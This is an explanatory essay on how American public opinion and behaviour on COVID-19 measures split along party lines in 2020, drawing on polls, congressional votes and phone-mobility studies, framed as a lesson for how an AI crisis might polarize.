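# How COVID-19 measures became partisan in the United States, and what that implies for an AI crisis

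## What a partisan split is and how it is measured

COVID-19, a respiratory disease that first appeared in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, reached the United States by January 2020 and killed more than a million Americans. In the first weeks, most supporters of both parties backed strong measures against it. But by the end of 2020, a person's party was a fair guide to whether they wore a mask, wanted schools open or planned to take a vaccine. *The Costs of Polarizing a Pandemic*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, follows this division through every phase of the epidemic, from judgments of risk to vaccination.

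The same review attributes the American death toll in large part to this division. Research on polarization does not yet support so strong a claim. Ipekci, Filsinger and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, searched twelve databases and found only nine studies that measured how polarization related to health behavior or health outcomes. All nine used data from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether polarization came before the differences in health. Only one looked at deaths, across 165 European regions, and it found no clear association with polarization.

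People concerned about AI risks cite the partisan split over COVID-19 because opinion on AI safety, like opinion on epidemic control before 2020, at first differed little by party. They fear that an AI crisis could divide the parties just as quickly. An AI crisis here means a sudden, widely noticed harm or near-disaster that AI causes or enables and that leads to demands for emergency government action.

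### The vocabulary

*Issue polarization* means that the parties' supporters move apart in their views on a question. If in March 80% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans want restaurants closed, and in June 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans do, the issue has polarized. *Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters. For example, a Democrat might hate to have a Republican neighbor without knowing the neighbor's views on restaurants. Either kind can occur without the other. Ipekci and colleagues set aside 31 papers because the papers recorded only which party people supported, not how far apart or how hostile the two sides were.

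A *leader cue*, which political scientists usually call an "elite cue," is a signal from a politician or party that supporters use to form their own view. For example, someone takes a leader cue when they hear the president praise a malaria drug they had never heard of and conclude that it works. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons why people do this. Following a trusted politician saves effort and usually leads people to a view close to their own interests, and it reaffirms their loyalty to a party. Cues matter most on new and difficult issues, such as COVID-19 in early 2020, where people depend on the news for what they know.

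*Motivated reasoning* is judging evidence by whether it suits a view or group one already favors. For example, a person might look for flaws in every study that favors masks but accept every unfavorable study without checking it. A leader cue gives people a conclusion, whereas motivated reasoning affects how they judge evidence they see for themselves, so it can keep two parties divided even when both read the same study.

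*Reactance*, a term from the psychologist Jack Brehm's work in the 1960s, means resisting a request because it feels like a threat to one's freedom. For example, a shopper might refuse to wear a mask because the store requires it, even though he would have worn one if asked politely. This reaction need not involve party, but it will look partisan in a survey if one party's supporters resent such orders more than the other's.

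A *rally effect* is a temporary rise in support for leaders at the start of a national crisis, such as a jump in a governor's approval in the week of the first closures. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* describes examples from Denmark, where even unemployed people expressed more trust in political institutions during the first three weeks of lockdown, and from New Zealand, where trust in the government rose over the first 18 days. This unity tends to fade. *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, a research review, cites the British Academy's finding that almost every indicator of togetherness in the United Kingdom had returned to its earlier level by September 2020. Agreement between the parties in the first month of an emergency is therefore weak evidence that they will still agree in the sixth.

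### The partisan gap and the feeling thermometer

The *partisan gap* is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who hold a view or report a behavior. If 94% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans support a measure, the gap is 9 points.

The gap between the parties is easy to misread. Each party's share has sampling error, and the gap combines the error of both. With 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans in the sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2 points on the 94%, about 3 on the 85% and nearly 4 on the gap, so a gap of 9 points could plausibly be 5 or 13. The gap also depends on whom a pollster counts as a Democrat or Republican. Most Americans who call themselves independents say, when pressed, that they lean toward a party, and two polls from the same week can give different gaps because only one includes these leaners. A change in the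 gap also doesn't show which party moved. A 20-point increase could mean that Republican support for a measure fell by 20 points, that Democratic support rose by 20, or that each shifted by 10 in opposite directions.

The standard measure of affective polarization is the feeling thermometer, a question in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Respondents rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees, where ratings above 50 are favorable, ratings below 50 are unfavorable, and 50 is neutral. The usual formula, given by the University of Arizona's voter project, subtracts the rating of the other party from the rating of one's own. A person who gives 75 to their own party and 20 to the other scores 55. Ipekci and colleagues describe a version that uses the absolute value of the difference, which changes the score only for the occasional respondent who prefers the other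 party. Someone who rates their own party 40 and the other 60 scores −20 under the usual formula and 20 under this version. Researchers then average the scores over everyone in the sample.

Affective polarization was high before the virus arrived. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports that in live interviews the average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, while ratings of people's own party held fairly steady after the mid-1970s. People who fill in the questionnaire alone rate the opposite party about 6 to 8 points lower, presumably because they feel less need to be polite.

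The meaning of a low number is less certain. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, warns against reading it as hatred, because respondents asked about "the Republican Party" may be thinking of politicians and activists rather than their neighbors. Morris Fiorina of the Hoover Institution goes further. He argues that respondents face no consequences for their answers, so a zero for the other party may be a way of cheering for their own. Some answers about COVID-19 raise the same doubt, so evidence of what people did, such as vaccination records, deserves more weight than what they told pollsters.

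### Zaller's account of how opinion changes

A gap that opens within months needs a mechanism. The one that most researchers start from is the work of the political scientist John Zaller. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treated opinion change as two steps: a person receives a political message, and then accepts or rejects it. His book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) added a third step, in which people who face a survey question answer from whichever accepted ideas happen to come to mind. Hence the name, the receive-accept-sample model. The core of it is one line:

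P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept given received)

People who follow political news closely receive far more messages than people who do not, although a prominent enough message reaches nearly everyone. Whether people accept a message they receive depends on their values and loyalties. They tend to accept what fits their outlook and reject what clashes with it, and they can tell whether a message fits from the name or party attached to it.

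Suppose, using invented numbers, that 85% of Republicans and 94% of Democrats support closing businesses, and that a prominent Republican then says the closures have gone too far. The message reaches 60% of the measure's supporters in each party. Among the supporters it reaches, 30% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats accept it.

For Republican supporters, P(change) = 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, so support among Republicans falls to 85 × (1 − 0.18), or about 70%. For Democratic supporters, P(change) = 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, so support among Democrats falls to 94 × (1 − 0.03), or about 91%. The gap grows from 9 points to about 21, even though both parties heard the same words equally often. Most people in both parties still favor the closures.

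| Invented case | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 85% | 94% | 9 points |
| Reaches 60%; 30% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats accept | 70% | 91% | 21 points |
| Reaches 90%; same rates of acceptance | 62% | 90% | 28 points |
| Reaches 60%; 5% accept in both parties | 82% | 91% | 9 points |

The last row shows that a message that both parties receive but almost nobody accepts leaves the gap unchanged, however often people hear it. The gap opens when one party accepts the message more than the other, and wider reach then multiplies the effect. This calculation leaves out a good deal, notably replies from the other side and people who move from opposition to support.

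Under the model, there is no reason to expect a gap if no prominent politician sends a contrary message. Canada in early 2020 came close to that condition. Merkley and colleagues read 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of the Canadian parliament and found none, from any party, that called the danger overblown. In their survey of 2,499 citizens in early April, supporters of the three main parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the disease was or how much they kept their distance from others, after adjustment for ideology and background. Views did differ by ideology. On a 0-to-1 scale of perceived severity, consistent left-wingers scored 0.87 and consistent right-wingers 0.71, so some division can exist even when party leaders do not encourage it. The evidence covers only the opening weeks of the pandemic, when rally effects were strongest.

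Researchers dispute parts of the model. Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, argues that people respond to the share of messages on each side, not the number they receive. If there are 20 messages for a policy and 10 against it in a month, an attentive person who receives 90% of them and an inattentive person who receives 10% both hear two favorable messages for every unfavorable one. Enns found that the most and least informed Americans changed their minds about the Vietnam War and defense spending at the same time and in the same direction. If that holds for epidemics, ignoring politics does little to keep people from dividing by party.

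*The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais 2005) tested the theory on Canada's 1988 election, which the parties fought almost entirely over free trade with the United States. Reception worked as Zaller had predicted, with 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knowing where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But contrary to his prediction about acceptance, among voters who had received the messages, the more aware were no more likely than the less aware to bring their opinions into line with their existing loyalties. This result weakens Zaller's claims about attention more than the two-step idea itself, and it again suggests that a prominent enough dispute divides voters along party lines at every level of awareness.

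Zaller himself raised the most serious qualification. Looking back after twenty years in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) judged the core model sound and the evidence that leaders shape opinion stronger than ever, but he conceded that politicians often guess what their voters will want and say that. Such a cue is partly an effect of opinion, so attributing all of a later shift to it overstates the leader's influence. He also cited evidence that people repeat their party's line on an issue without giving it much weight when they vote. An account of each COVID-19 dispute therefore has to establish whether Republican politicians moved before their supporters did, and whether the supporters' behavior changed along with their survey answers.

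### Who decided what

Americans received pandemic instructions from several offices at once, often held by different parties. The states could close businesses and order people to stay home under their police power, a general authority to protect health and safety. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law institute at Harvard, traces the use of this power in epidemics to the Supreme Court's 1905 decision in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*. Most governors had issued emergency orders closing businesses and restricting movement by March 30, according to the National Governors Association's *Scope of Federal Authority to Alter State Responses to COVID-19* (2020). Counties and cities added their own orders, and some legislatures fought their governors over how far the power extended, most bitterly where the two belonged to different parties.

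On April 13, President Donald Trump told reporters that his authority over lifting the state orders "is total" (Law360, *Trump Likely Doesn't Have Power To Reopen Businesses*). He almost certainly did not have that authority. A Congressional Research Service legal briefing (2020) found no statute that gave him the power to lift stay-at-home orders and no history of presidents using such a power. He could declare emergencies, release federal aid, restrict entry to the country and direct companies to fill urgent government contracts. Under the Defense Production Act, he could probably also keep a critical industry open over a governor's objection. He could withhold federal money from a defiant state only where Congress had allowed it, and the courts limit how coercive such a threat can be. He could also try to persuade people, and he had a larger audience than any governor.

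The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, mostly issued recommendations rather than *mandates*, which are legal or employer requirements backed by a penalty. CDC could give binding orders in a narrower set of cases. For example, it quarantined 195 Americans whom the government had flown home from China, and it stopped cruise ships from sailing. The limits of its powers were unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* concludes that a broad reading of the agency's main statute might cover a requirement to wear masks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which tests, drugs and vaccines could be used.

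Local boards and superintendents ran public schools under state law. In March 2020 most governors closed every public school in their state, but local districts made most of the decisions about reopening that fall. A Republican parent in a state with a Democratic governor could hear different messages from the White House, the governor and the school board.

### Timeline

The dates for 2020 follow CDC's own historical timeline.

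- **January 20, 2020:** CDC reports the first laboratory-confirmed US case.
- **March 13:** The Trump administration declares a nationwide emergency.
- **March 15–19:** States begin to close schools, restaurants and bars; California orders residents to stay home.
- **April 3:** CDC recommends that everyone wear a mask outside the home.
- **April 16–24:** The White House publishes a reopening plan; Georgia, Alaska and Oklahoma partially reopen.
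- **April 30:** The administration launches Operation Warp Speed, its program to fund and speed up vaccines; Trump presents it publicly on May 15.
- **June 15:** FDA withdraws its emergency authorization of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19.
- **December 11–14:** FDA authorizes the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech; vaccinations begin.
- **2021:** Joe Biden becomes president on January 20 and on September 9 announces a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers.
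- **January 13, 2022:** The Supreme Court blocks the employer rule and allows a vaccine mandate for most health care workers.

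## Party agreement and disagreement in March and April 2020

In March and April 2020, most Democrats and most Republicans supported the main emergency measures and thought well of health officials and governors. But they already disagreed about how dangerous the virus was and how well President Trump was handling it, and Democrats and Republicans in Congress emphasized different parts of the problem. Some people call these weeks a "bipartisan phase," which is accurate for most of the measures but not for the parties' views of the danger.

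### Relief votes in Congress

Congress passed three relief bills in March 2020. The first provided $8.3 billion, more than three times what Trump had requested, yet it passed the House 415-2 and the Senate 96-1, PBS reported. All three members who voted against it were Republicans. One of them, Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona, called the package "bloated," according to The Week's *House passes coronavirus spending bill 415 to 2*.

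The Families First Coronavirus Response Act, which provided free testing and emergency sick leave, met more resistance. ProPublica's *House Vote 102* lists 363 members in favor and 40 against. All 40 were Republicans, and another 140 Republicans voted for the bill. The Senate passed it 90-8 on March 18, with all eight noes from Republicans. The Congressional Record (2020) shows that a Democratic amendment on paid leave had failed 47-51 earlier that afternoon on a strict party-line vote.

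The largest bill, the CARES Act, provided about $2.2 trillion for workers, businesses and hospitals. The Senate passed it 96-0 on March 25, after several days of conflict. Senators had deadlocked 47-47 on a procedural vote on March 22, according to E&E News' *Stimulus talks falter as virus spreads on Capitol Hill*. Democrats blocked the bill again the next day, when it won 49 of the 60 votes it needed. The Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, accused them of holding out for unrelated "wish-list items" such as solar tax credits, according to Fortune's *Democrats block McConnell’s $2 trillion stimulus plan a second time* (2020).

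On the night the Senate passed the CARES Act unanimously, it first split 48-48 on whether to stop unemployment benefits from exceeding a worker's former wages, with only three senators crossing party lines. The Congressional Record lists both votes under *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* because the Senate wrote the CARES Act into an old tax bill with that title. The House then passed the act by voice vote, which leaves no record of who opposed it. Fortune (2020) reported that Trump thanked both parties as he signed it, though only Republican lawmakers stood beside him.

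The 96-0 vote therefore shows only that every senator present preferred this bill to no bill, and the parties may still have disagreed about what should be in it. Parties can compromise on a spending bill by each adding things they want. An order closing businesses gives them less to trade, and governors had already begun to split by party over these orders. *Democrats more worried than Republicans about virus, but all concerned* (Scanlan 2020) reports that 27 states had ordered nonessential businesses to close by March 26, including 20 of the 24 states with Democratic governors but only 7 of the 26 with Republican governors. The epidemic explains part of the difference, since the four states with the most cases all had Democratic governors. But Florida, Georgia and Texas also had large outbreaks, and their Republican governors had not yet ordered such closures.

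### What the public thought

The best national poll of those weeks appears in Pew Research Center's *Worries About Coronavirus Surge, as Most Americans Expect a Recession* (2020). From March 19 to 24, Pew surveyed 11,537 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. It counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party. The party figures on schools come from Pew's *5 facts about partisan reactions to COVID-19 in the U.S.*, which uses the same survey.

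| View, March 19–24, 2020 | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting international travel is necessary | 94% | 96% | 2 points |
| State elected officials are doing a good or excellent job | 69% | 72% | 3 points |
| Closing schools is necessary | 94% | 85% | 9 points |
| Public health officials are doing a good or excellent job | 74% | 84% | 10 points |
| The outbreak is a "significant crisis" | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
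| Closing most businesses is necessary | 81% | 61% | 20 points |
| The outbreak is a major threat to public health | 78% | 52% | 26 points |
| The news media are doing a good or excellent job | 68% | 37% | 31 points |
| Trump's response is good or excellent | 18% | 83% | 65 points |

Large majorities of both parties supported most of the measures. Business closures were a partial exception. Most Republicans thought them necessary, but the share was 20 points lower than among Democrats, a wider gap than on whether the country faced a significant crisis.

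Republicans rated public health officials slightly higher than Democrats did, perhaps because many of those officials worked for a Republican administration. The direction of the difference depended on the question. In a mid-March Marist poll that Scanlan cites, 87% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans trusted what health officials told them. Opinions of state officials depended somewhat on which party governed the state. Among Republicans, 79% praised state officials where their own party governed and 59% where Democrats did. Among Democrats, 76% praised them where their own party governed and 60% where Republicans did.

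Democrats and Republicans already differed over how serious a threat the virus was before most of the closures. When Pew first asked, on March 10–16, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans saw it as a major threat to the nation's health. About a week later, both figures had risen by 19 points, so the gap was still 26 points. Behavior followed the same pattern. Gallup found on March 13–15 that 32% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans were avoiding small gatherings. A week later, both shares had risen by about 45 points. Republicans were by then much more likely to avoid small gatherings than Democrats had been the week before, but they were still about 20 points behind Democrats.

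Mark Lurie, an epidemiologist at Brown University, told Scanlan that the partisan gap would eventually "get washed away" as more people saw the disease in their own families. Pew's survey already gave some reason to doubt this. In states with many cases, 33% of Republicans said that Americans were overreacting, compared with 42% in states with few. But Republicans in the states with many cases were still more likely to say so than Democrats in the states with the fewest.

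A month later the measures remained popular. *The State of the Nation* (Lazer, Baum et al., 2020) surveyed 22,912 people in all 50 states from April 17 to 26. The respondents came from an online pool of volunteers, not a random sample, so the figures are less reliable than Pew's despite the survey's size. Of those surveyed, 91% supported closing schools and 83% supported closing most businesses. Only 7% wanted to reopen the economy immediately, and 96% of Democrats and 89% of Republicans opposed this. Even in Georgia, Oklahoma and South Carolina, which had begun to reopen, about 60% wanted to wait at least four weeks.

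Nearly everyone opposed immediate reopening, the most extreme option offered, but Republicans and Democrats disagreed about how long to wait. The median Republican wanted to wait two to four weeks and the median Democrat six to eight, so they would disagree about reopening once the shorter wait had passed. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* cites an ABC News/Ipsos poll from early May in which 92% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans opposed immediate reopening. Differences between the polls may explain some of this change, but probably not most of it.

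The parties already disagreed on other matters in April. Among Democrats, 63% said the federal government was not taking the outbreak seriously enough, compared with 14% of Republicans. Large majorities of both parties trusted the CDC at least somewhat, but 55% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans trusted it "a lot." More Democrats than Republicans reported wearing masks outside the home (64% to 51%).

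### Differences in behavior

*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from a survey taken the same week as Pew's. On March 20–23, the polling company YouGov asked a representative sample of 3,000 adults 38 questions about what they were doing, how worried they were and which policies they supported.

Democrats and Republicans differ in age, income and where they live, so a raw gap might have little to do with party. The political scientists adjusted for such differences with a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes:

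logit(P(Y = 1)) = α + β × Partisanship + γX

P(Y = 1) is the probability that a person reports a behavior, such as avoiding gatherings. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). X stands for the person's gender, age, race, marital status, income, education, state and type of county. The coefficient β measures the difference associated with party after adjusting for those traits. Because 38 comparisons would produce a few apparent gaps by chance, the researchers set a stricter threshold than usual for statistical significance.

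Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than comparable Republicans to report avoiding contact with others, 12 points more likely to report avoiding gatherings and 9 points more likely to report washing their hands more often. The margin of error was about 4 points on the first two figures and 3 on the third. The widest gap in behavior, 19 points, was in seeking information about the virus. By comparison, people with family incomes of $150,000 were only 8 points more likely to report avoiding contact than those with $50,000, a difference that chance could explain.

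The gaps remained when the researchers controlled for local cases and deaths, and for whether people got their news from right-wing outlets. Among city residents, the gaps also remained after controlling for local restrictions. In a separate test, an algorithm selected the most useful predictors of each answer from 87 candidates. Being a Democrat was selected for 31 of the 38 questions. The next most frequent predictor, having only a high school education, was selected for 17.

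Gadarian and colleagues found no gap between the parties in support for aid to companies, restrictions on domestic travel or letting state governments lead the health response. On other policies, each party supported some precautions more than the other did. Democrats were more supportive of canceling public events, paid sick leave and public funding of tests and treatment, while Republicans were more supportive of restricting international travel and postponing elections.

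Gadarian and colleagues' result on international travel seems to contradict Pew's finding that over 90% of both parties favored restrictions. The likely reason is that Pew asked whether a step was necessary, while Gadarian and colleagues used a five-point scale that also captures how strongly people feel, so two people who both call a travel ban necessary could give very different answers. This also explains much of the difference between the two surveys' conclusions. Pew emphasized that majorities of both parties agreed, whereas Gadarian and colleagues looked for differences between the parties, which can be sizable even when most people in both parties agree.

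Gadarian and colleagues' data show partisan differences, but their survey lasted only four days, so it cannot support their conclusion that the differences were "entrenched from the earliest days of the pandemic." The researchers acknowledge that it also cannot establish that party caused the differences. The division was also much milder than the one over reopening in May, when the two parties' majorities were on opposite sides. In this survey the gaps were 9 or 17 points, and most people in both parties were taking precautions.

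How people behaved is also uncertain, because the evidence is what they told pollsters. Democrats may have exaggerated their caution, and Republicans their indifference, to show which side they were on. In late April, Lazer and colleagues asked the more concrete question of how many people from outside the household respondents had met in the past 24 hours, and the answers did not differ much by party. Perhaps stay-at-home orders had by then made everyone's days more alike, or perhaps people exaggerate less when they have to give a number.

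### Messages from Congress

Politicians' messages diverged before any of these surveys. In *Elusive consensus*, Green, Edgerton and colleagues (2020) studied tweets about the virus by members of Congress from January 17 to March 31. Democrats tweeted about the virus more often and stressed the threats to public health and American workers, while Republicans put more emphasis on China and businesses.

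To measure how far apart the parties were, the researchers tested how well a computer model could tell a Democrat's tweet from a Republican's, given only the text and the date. The more differently the parties wrote about the virus, the more accurate the model could be. It assigned 76% of the tweets to the right party. Because Democrats tweeted more about the virus, always answering "Democrat" would probably have been right more than half the time, and this is a better baseline for the 76% than random guessing.

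The 76% also measures differences in what the parties emphasized, not whether they contradicted each other. A Democrat who wrote about sick leave and a Republican who wrote about loans to small firms would be easy to tell apart, even if both urged people to stay home. *Meaningful messaging* (Box-Steffensmeier and Moses, 2021) found that the parties' posts also differed clearly in tone.

The timing fits the theory that public opinion follows cues from leaders. Polarization in tweets by members of Congress peaked in mid-February, weeks after the first confirmed American case and about a month before Pew found its 26-point gap in perceived threat. But Green and colleagues show only that the division in Congress matched the division among the public. Members may have been writing what they expected their voters to want, a possibility Zaller warned about.

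### The rally effect

Trump's job approval rose only 5 points in March 2020, from 44% early in the month to 49% in the middle, according to Gallup. It rose 6 points among Democrats and 8 among independents, but Republican approval had little room to rise because it was already above 90%. The 49% only matched his previous best, from around the time of his impeachment trial that winter. Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to George W. Bush had gained at least 10 points in at least one national emergency, and Bush gained 35 after the September 11 attacks. Gallup attributes the smaller gains under Barack Obama and Trump to polarization, because the other party's supporters now hardly ever approve of a president.

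Briefly, more Democrats approved of Trump's handling of the virus than of his presidency as a whole. In mid-March 27% approved of his response, but by late April Gallup found that only 11% did. Among Republicans, approval fell only slightly, from 94% to 91%.

Other leaders did much better in the polls. UNC College of Arts & Sciences (2020) describes a study of the first 120 days of 2020 in which approval rose by an average of 14 points for world leaders and by 15 to 20 points for American governors. Gallup found that nearly eight in ten Americans in late April approved of their state government's handling of the crisis. Lazer and colleagues found that every governor outscored Trump in their own state, by 66% to 44% on average. Some of the most popular governors, including the Republicans in Maryland and Massachusetts and the Democrat in Kentucky, led states that usually favor the other party.

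Not every governor's approval rose. *Defying the Rally During COVID-19 Pandemic* (Shino and Binder, 2020) compared Florida voters' opinions of Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, before and after he announced a stay-at-home order on April 1. His approval fell by 7 points, which Shino and Binder take as evidence that partisanship can weaken a rally.

Where governors gained support, it crossed party lines but did not last. In April 2020, 57% of Republicans with a Democratic governor approved of the governor's handling of the outbreak, according to the COVID States Project, the university group that ran Lazer and colleagues' survey. Two years later, 19% did. Hostility to the other party cannot fully explain the drop, because Republicans' approval of Republican governors also fell, from 77% to 44%.

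## Stay-at-home orders and reopening

In March 2020 most Republicans and Democrats agreed on closing schools and businesses, but not on when to reopen them. On April 7–12, Pew Research Center (2020) asked people whether they worried more that states would lift restrictions too quickly or not quickly enough. Among Democrats, 81% said too quickly. Republicans were almost evenly divided, with 51% saying too quickly and 46% not quickly enough. Over the next five weeks many Republicans came to oppose the stay-at-home orders.

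### The reopening plan and the protests

On April 16 the White House published guidelines for reopening in three phases. A state was supposed to enter the first phase only after 14 days of declining symptoms and cases, and if its health workers could get tests. Trump had claimed "total" authority over reopening three days earlier, but he now told the governors they would decide for themselves.

The next day Trump posted "LIBERATE MINNESOTA!", "LIBERATE MICHIGAN!" and "LIBERATE VIRGINIA" (MPR News, *‘LIBERATE!’: Trump pushes states to lift virus restrictions*, 2020). All three states had Democratic governors. That evening a reporter asked him whether these states should lift their orders. He said no, but added that "elements of what they have done is too much" (Cathey, *Coronavirus government response updates*, 2020). The following week he said he strongly disagreed with Georgia's Republican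 governor, Brian Kemp, about reopening businesses such as tattoo parlors so soon.

The protests began before the posts. More than 3,000 people, many with Trump flags and hats, demonstrated in Michigan on April 15, and others had protested in Ohio, Texas, North Carolina, Kentucky and Virginia. But Trump had been calling for an early reopening since March, so these protests don't show that Republican voters took up the position before he did. On April 30 protesters, some carrying rifles, entered the Michigan capitol.

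Governors did not divide neatly by party at first. Texas and Florida took small steps toward reopening on April 17, but the Republican governors of Wyoming and West Virginia said they needed more testing first, and Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, let golf courses open. Over the whole spring, though, party mattered a great deal. In *The Party-Line Pandemic*, Camobreco and He (2021) counted the days between each state's peak in new cases and the first easing of its order. After adjusting for infections, deaths, age, density, income and education, they found that only the governor's party was a statistically significant predictor of that gap. One weakness is that they took each state's peak from the period before June 15. If reopening early caused more infections, it would have moved the peak later and made the reopening look hastier than it was.

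In mid-May, Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which had a conservative majority, sided with the Republican legislature and struck down Evers' order. Some residents went to taverns right after the ruling.

### How far opinion moved

Two pollsters repeated the same question during these weeks, so their figures are the best guide to how much opinion changed. The table also includes a widely cited ABC News/Ipsos poll, which used a different question.

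| View | Date (2020) | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor stay-at-home orders (AP-NORC) | April 16–20 | 91% | 70% | 21 points |
| Favor stay-at-home orders (AP-NORC) | May 14–18 | 78% | 45% | 33 points |
| Reopen immediately (COVID States Project) | Late April | 2% | 9% | 7 points |
| Reopen immediately (COVID States Project) | Early May | 3% | 19% | 16 points |
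| Reopen immediately (COVID States Project) | Late May | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
| Oppose opening the country now (ABC News/Ipsos) | May 6–7 | 92% | 35% | 57 points |

Support for stay-at-home orders fell by 25 points among Republicans and 13 among Democrats between the first AP-NORC figures (Associated Press, 2020) and the second (Beaumont and Fingerhut, 2020, *AP-NORC poll*). The share of Republicans who strongly favored the orders had already dropped from 51% in late March to 36% in April (WBUR, 2020).

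In late April, the COVID States Project found only 9% of Republicans in favor of immediate reopening. Two weeks later, *Reopening the country seen as greater risk among most Americans* (Karson, 2020) reported an ABC News/Ipsos poll in which just 35% were against it. Most of this apparent shift comes from the wording. The project's survey let people choose how long to wait, while the ABC question, which Ipsos (2020) published in full, offered only two answers: opening now was worth it to limit economic damage, or it was not worth it because of the lives that would be lost. A Republican who wanted to wait two weeks had to pick one. When the project repeated its original question in early May, 19% of Republicans wanted to reopen immediately, compared with 65% who chose the pro-opening answer in ABC's poll that same week. The project's next survey found 30%. The ABC poll also had a small sample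 of 532 adults.

Many Republicans who wanted to reopen in May did not think the closures had been a mistake. In a late-April ABC News/Ipsos poll, 82% of Republicans said the orders were responsible and saved lives, and 17% called them an overreaction. Beaumont and Fingerhut quote a retired Republican health worker in California who had supported strict lockdowns but thought they no longer served their purpose.

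### What phone data and surveys show about behavior

Republicans could have had good reasons to stay home less. Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, set these out in a simple economic model, in which people keep going out until

benefit of one more outing = added chance of infection × harm if infected

People in Republican areas might go out more because fewer of them can work from home, because they live far from the outbreaks and are less likely to be infected, or because they are healthier. Only a gap in how much people go out that remains after accounting for all three suggests that the parties saw the same danger differently.

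To look for such a gap, the economists used location data from about 45 million phones and counted visits to shops, restaurants and other places in each county from January 27 to July 12. They estimated

log(visits) = α × Republican vote share + county effect + state-and-week effect + controls

and let α, the association with party, change every week. The county effect removes permanent differences, such as a rural county having few shops. The state-and-week effect means that the model compares only counties in the same state in the same week, which removes the influence of statewide orders. The controls cover local cases and deaths, density, age, income, education, types of job, weather and local stay-at-home orders.

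In the week of April 6, 2020, a county where 81% had voted for Trump in 2016 had 11.5% more visits than a comparable county where 41% had. By the week of May 11, the gap had grown to 15.2%. The same method found no such gap in 2019. But visits had fallen by 64% nationally by early April, and the partisan difference was only about a fifteenth of that fall, so people in Republican counties had cut their visits almost as much as everyone else.

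Allcott and colleagues also surveyed 2,000 people on April 4–7 and asked them to predict how many new cases the country would confirm that month. Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 on average and strong Republicans about 174,000. The researchers offered half the respondents money for accuracy, which usually shrinks partisan gaps if people are only cheering for their side. It did not shrink this one, so the two groups probably did believe different things. (Both were far too optimistic, as the country confirmed more than 800,000 cases in April.)

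Camobreco and He asked whether party also affected how people responded to the orders. Using data from another company, they measured the farthest distance each phone traveled from its starting point each day and compared the county median with its level before the pandemic. They controlled for local infections, monthly unemployment, density, age, income and education. A stay-at-home order reduced movement by 7.45%. Movement was about 8% higher in a county that Trump had won by 55 points than in one he had won by 15, enough to cancel out the effect of the order. Trump won both of these counties, although Camobreco and He describe the result as people in a Republican county under lockdown moving as much as people in a Democratic county without one. Distance is also a rough measure of risk, since people can drive a long way alone without infecting anyone.

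Another study, *Who Do You Trust?*, compared counties as orders took effect at different times. It likewise found that the orders reduced movement substantially, but less in Republican-leaning counties.

County data cannot show which residents were going out, but surveys can. The political scientist Joshua Clinton and colleagues analyzed 1.1 million survey responses from April 4 to September 10, comparing Democrats and Republicans in the same state and adjusting for demographic and economic differences. By September, Republicans reported nearly twice as many social activities a day as Democrats, and party predicted activity better than local cases or deaths did, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt researchers discover strong correlation between partisanship and social mobility* (2020). The March surveys by Pew and Gallup contradict the university's description of the parties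 as similarly worried at first.

Lost income does not seem to explain the gap either. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* used Pew's March survey to compare people whose households had lost a job or pay with those whose households had not. Support for restrictions was much more strongly associated with party than with these losses.

None of these studies shows that party itself caused the difference. Republicans and Democrats also differ in religion, tolerance of risk, trust in government and the news they follow, and no set of controls captures all of that. The evidence on how Republicans reacted to danger is mixed. Clinton and colleagues found little sign that rising deaths made them more cautious, whereas Barbalat and Franck (2022), in *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens’ mobility*, found that people in Republican areas moved around less as deaths rose and more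 as the rules tightened. Barbalat and Franck's finding would fit reactance, meaning that people resisted the orders more than they doubted the disease.

### People at high risk, and how long the gap lasted

In *A tale of two pandemics*, Fan, Orhun and Turjeman found that on most measures, the partisan gap in precautions was about as large among people at high risk from COVID-19 as among people at low risk. They used 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021, and classed 57% of respondents as high-risk because they were at least 65 or had a condition such as diabetes or serious heart disease. In this group, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable Republicans to avoid seeing friends, and the gap did not shrink over the ten months. This suggests that people were not only expressing loyalty to a party, because those most likely to die should then have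 been the first to stop.

Fan and colleagues found almost no gap among people who followed both liberal and conservative news outlets. But people with moderate views are more likely to follow both, so this may not mean that following both makes people agree.

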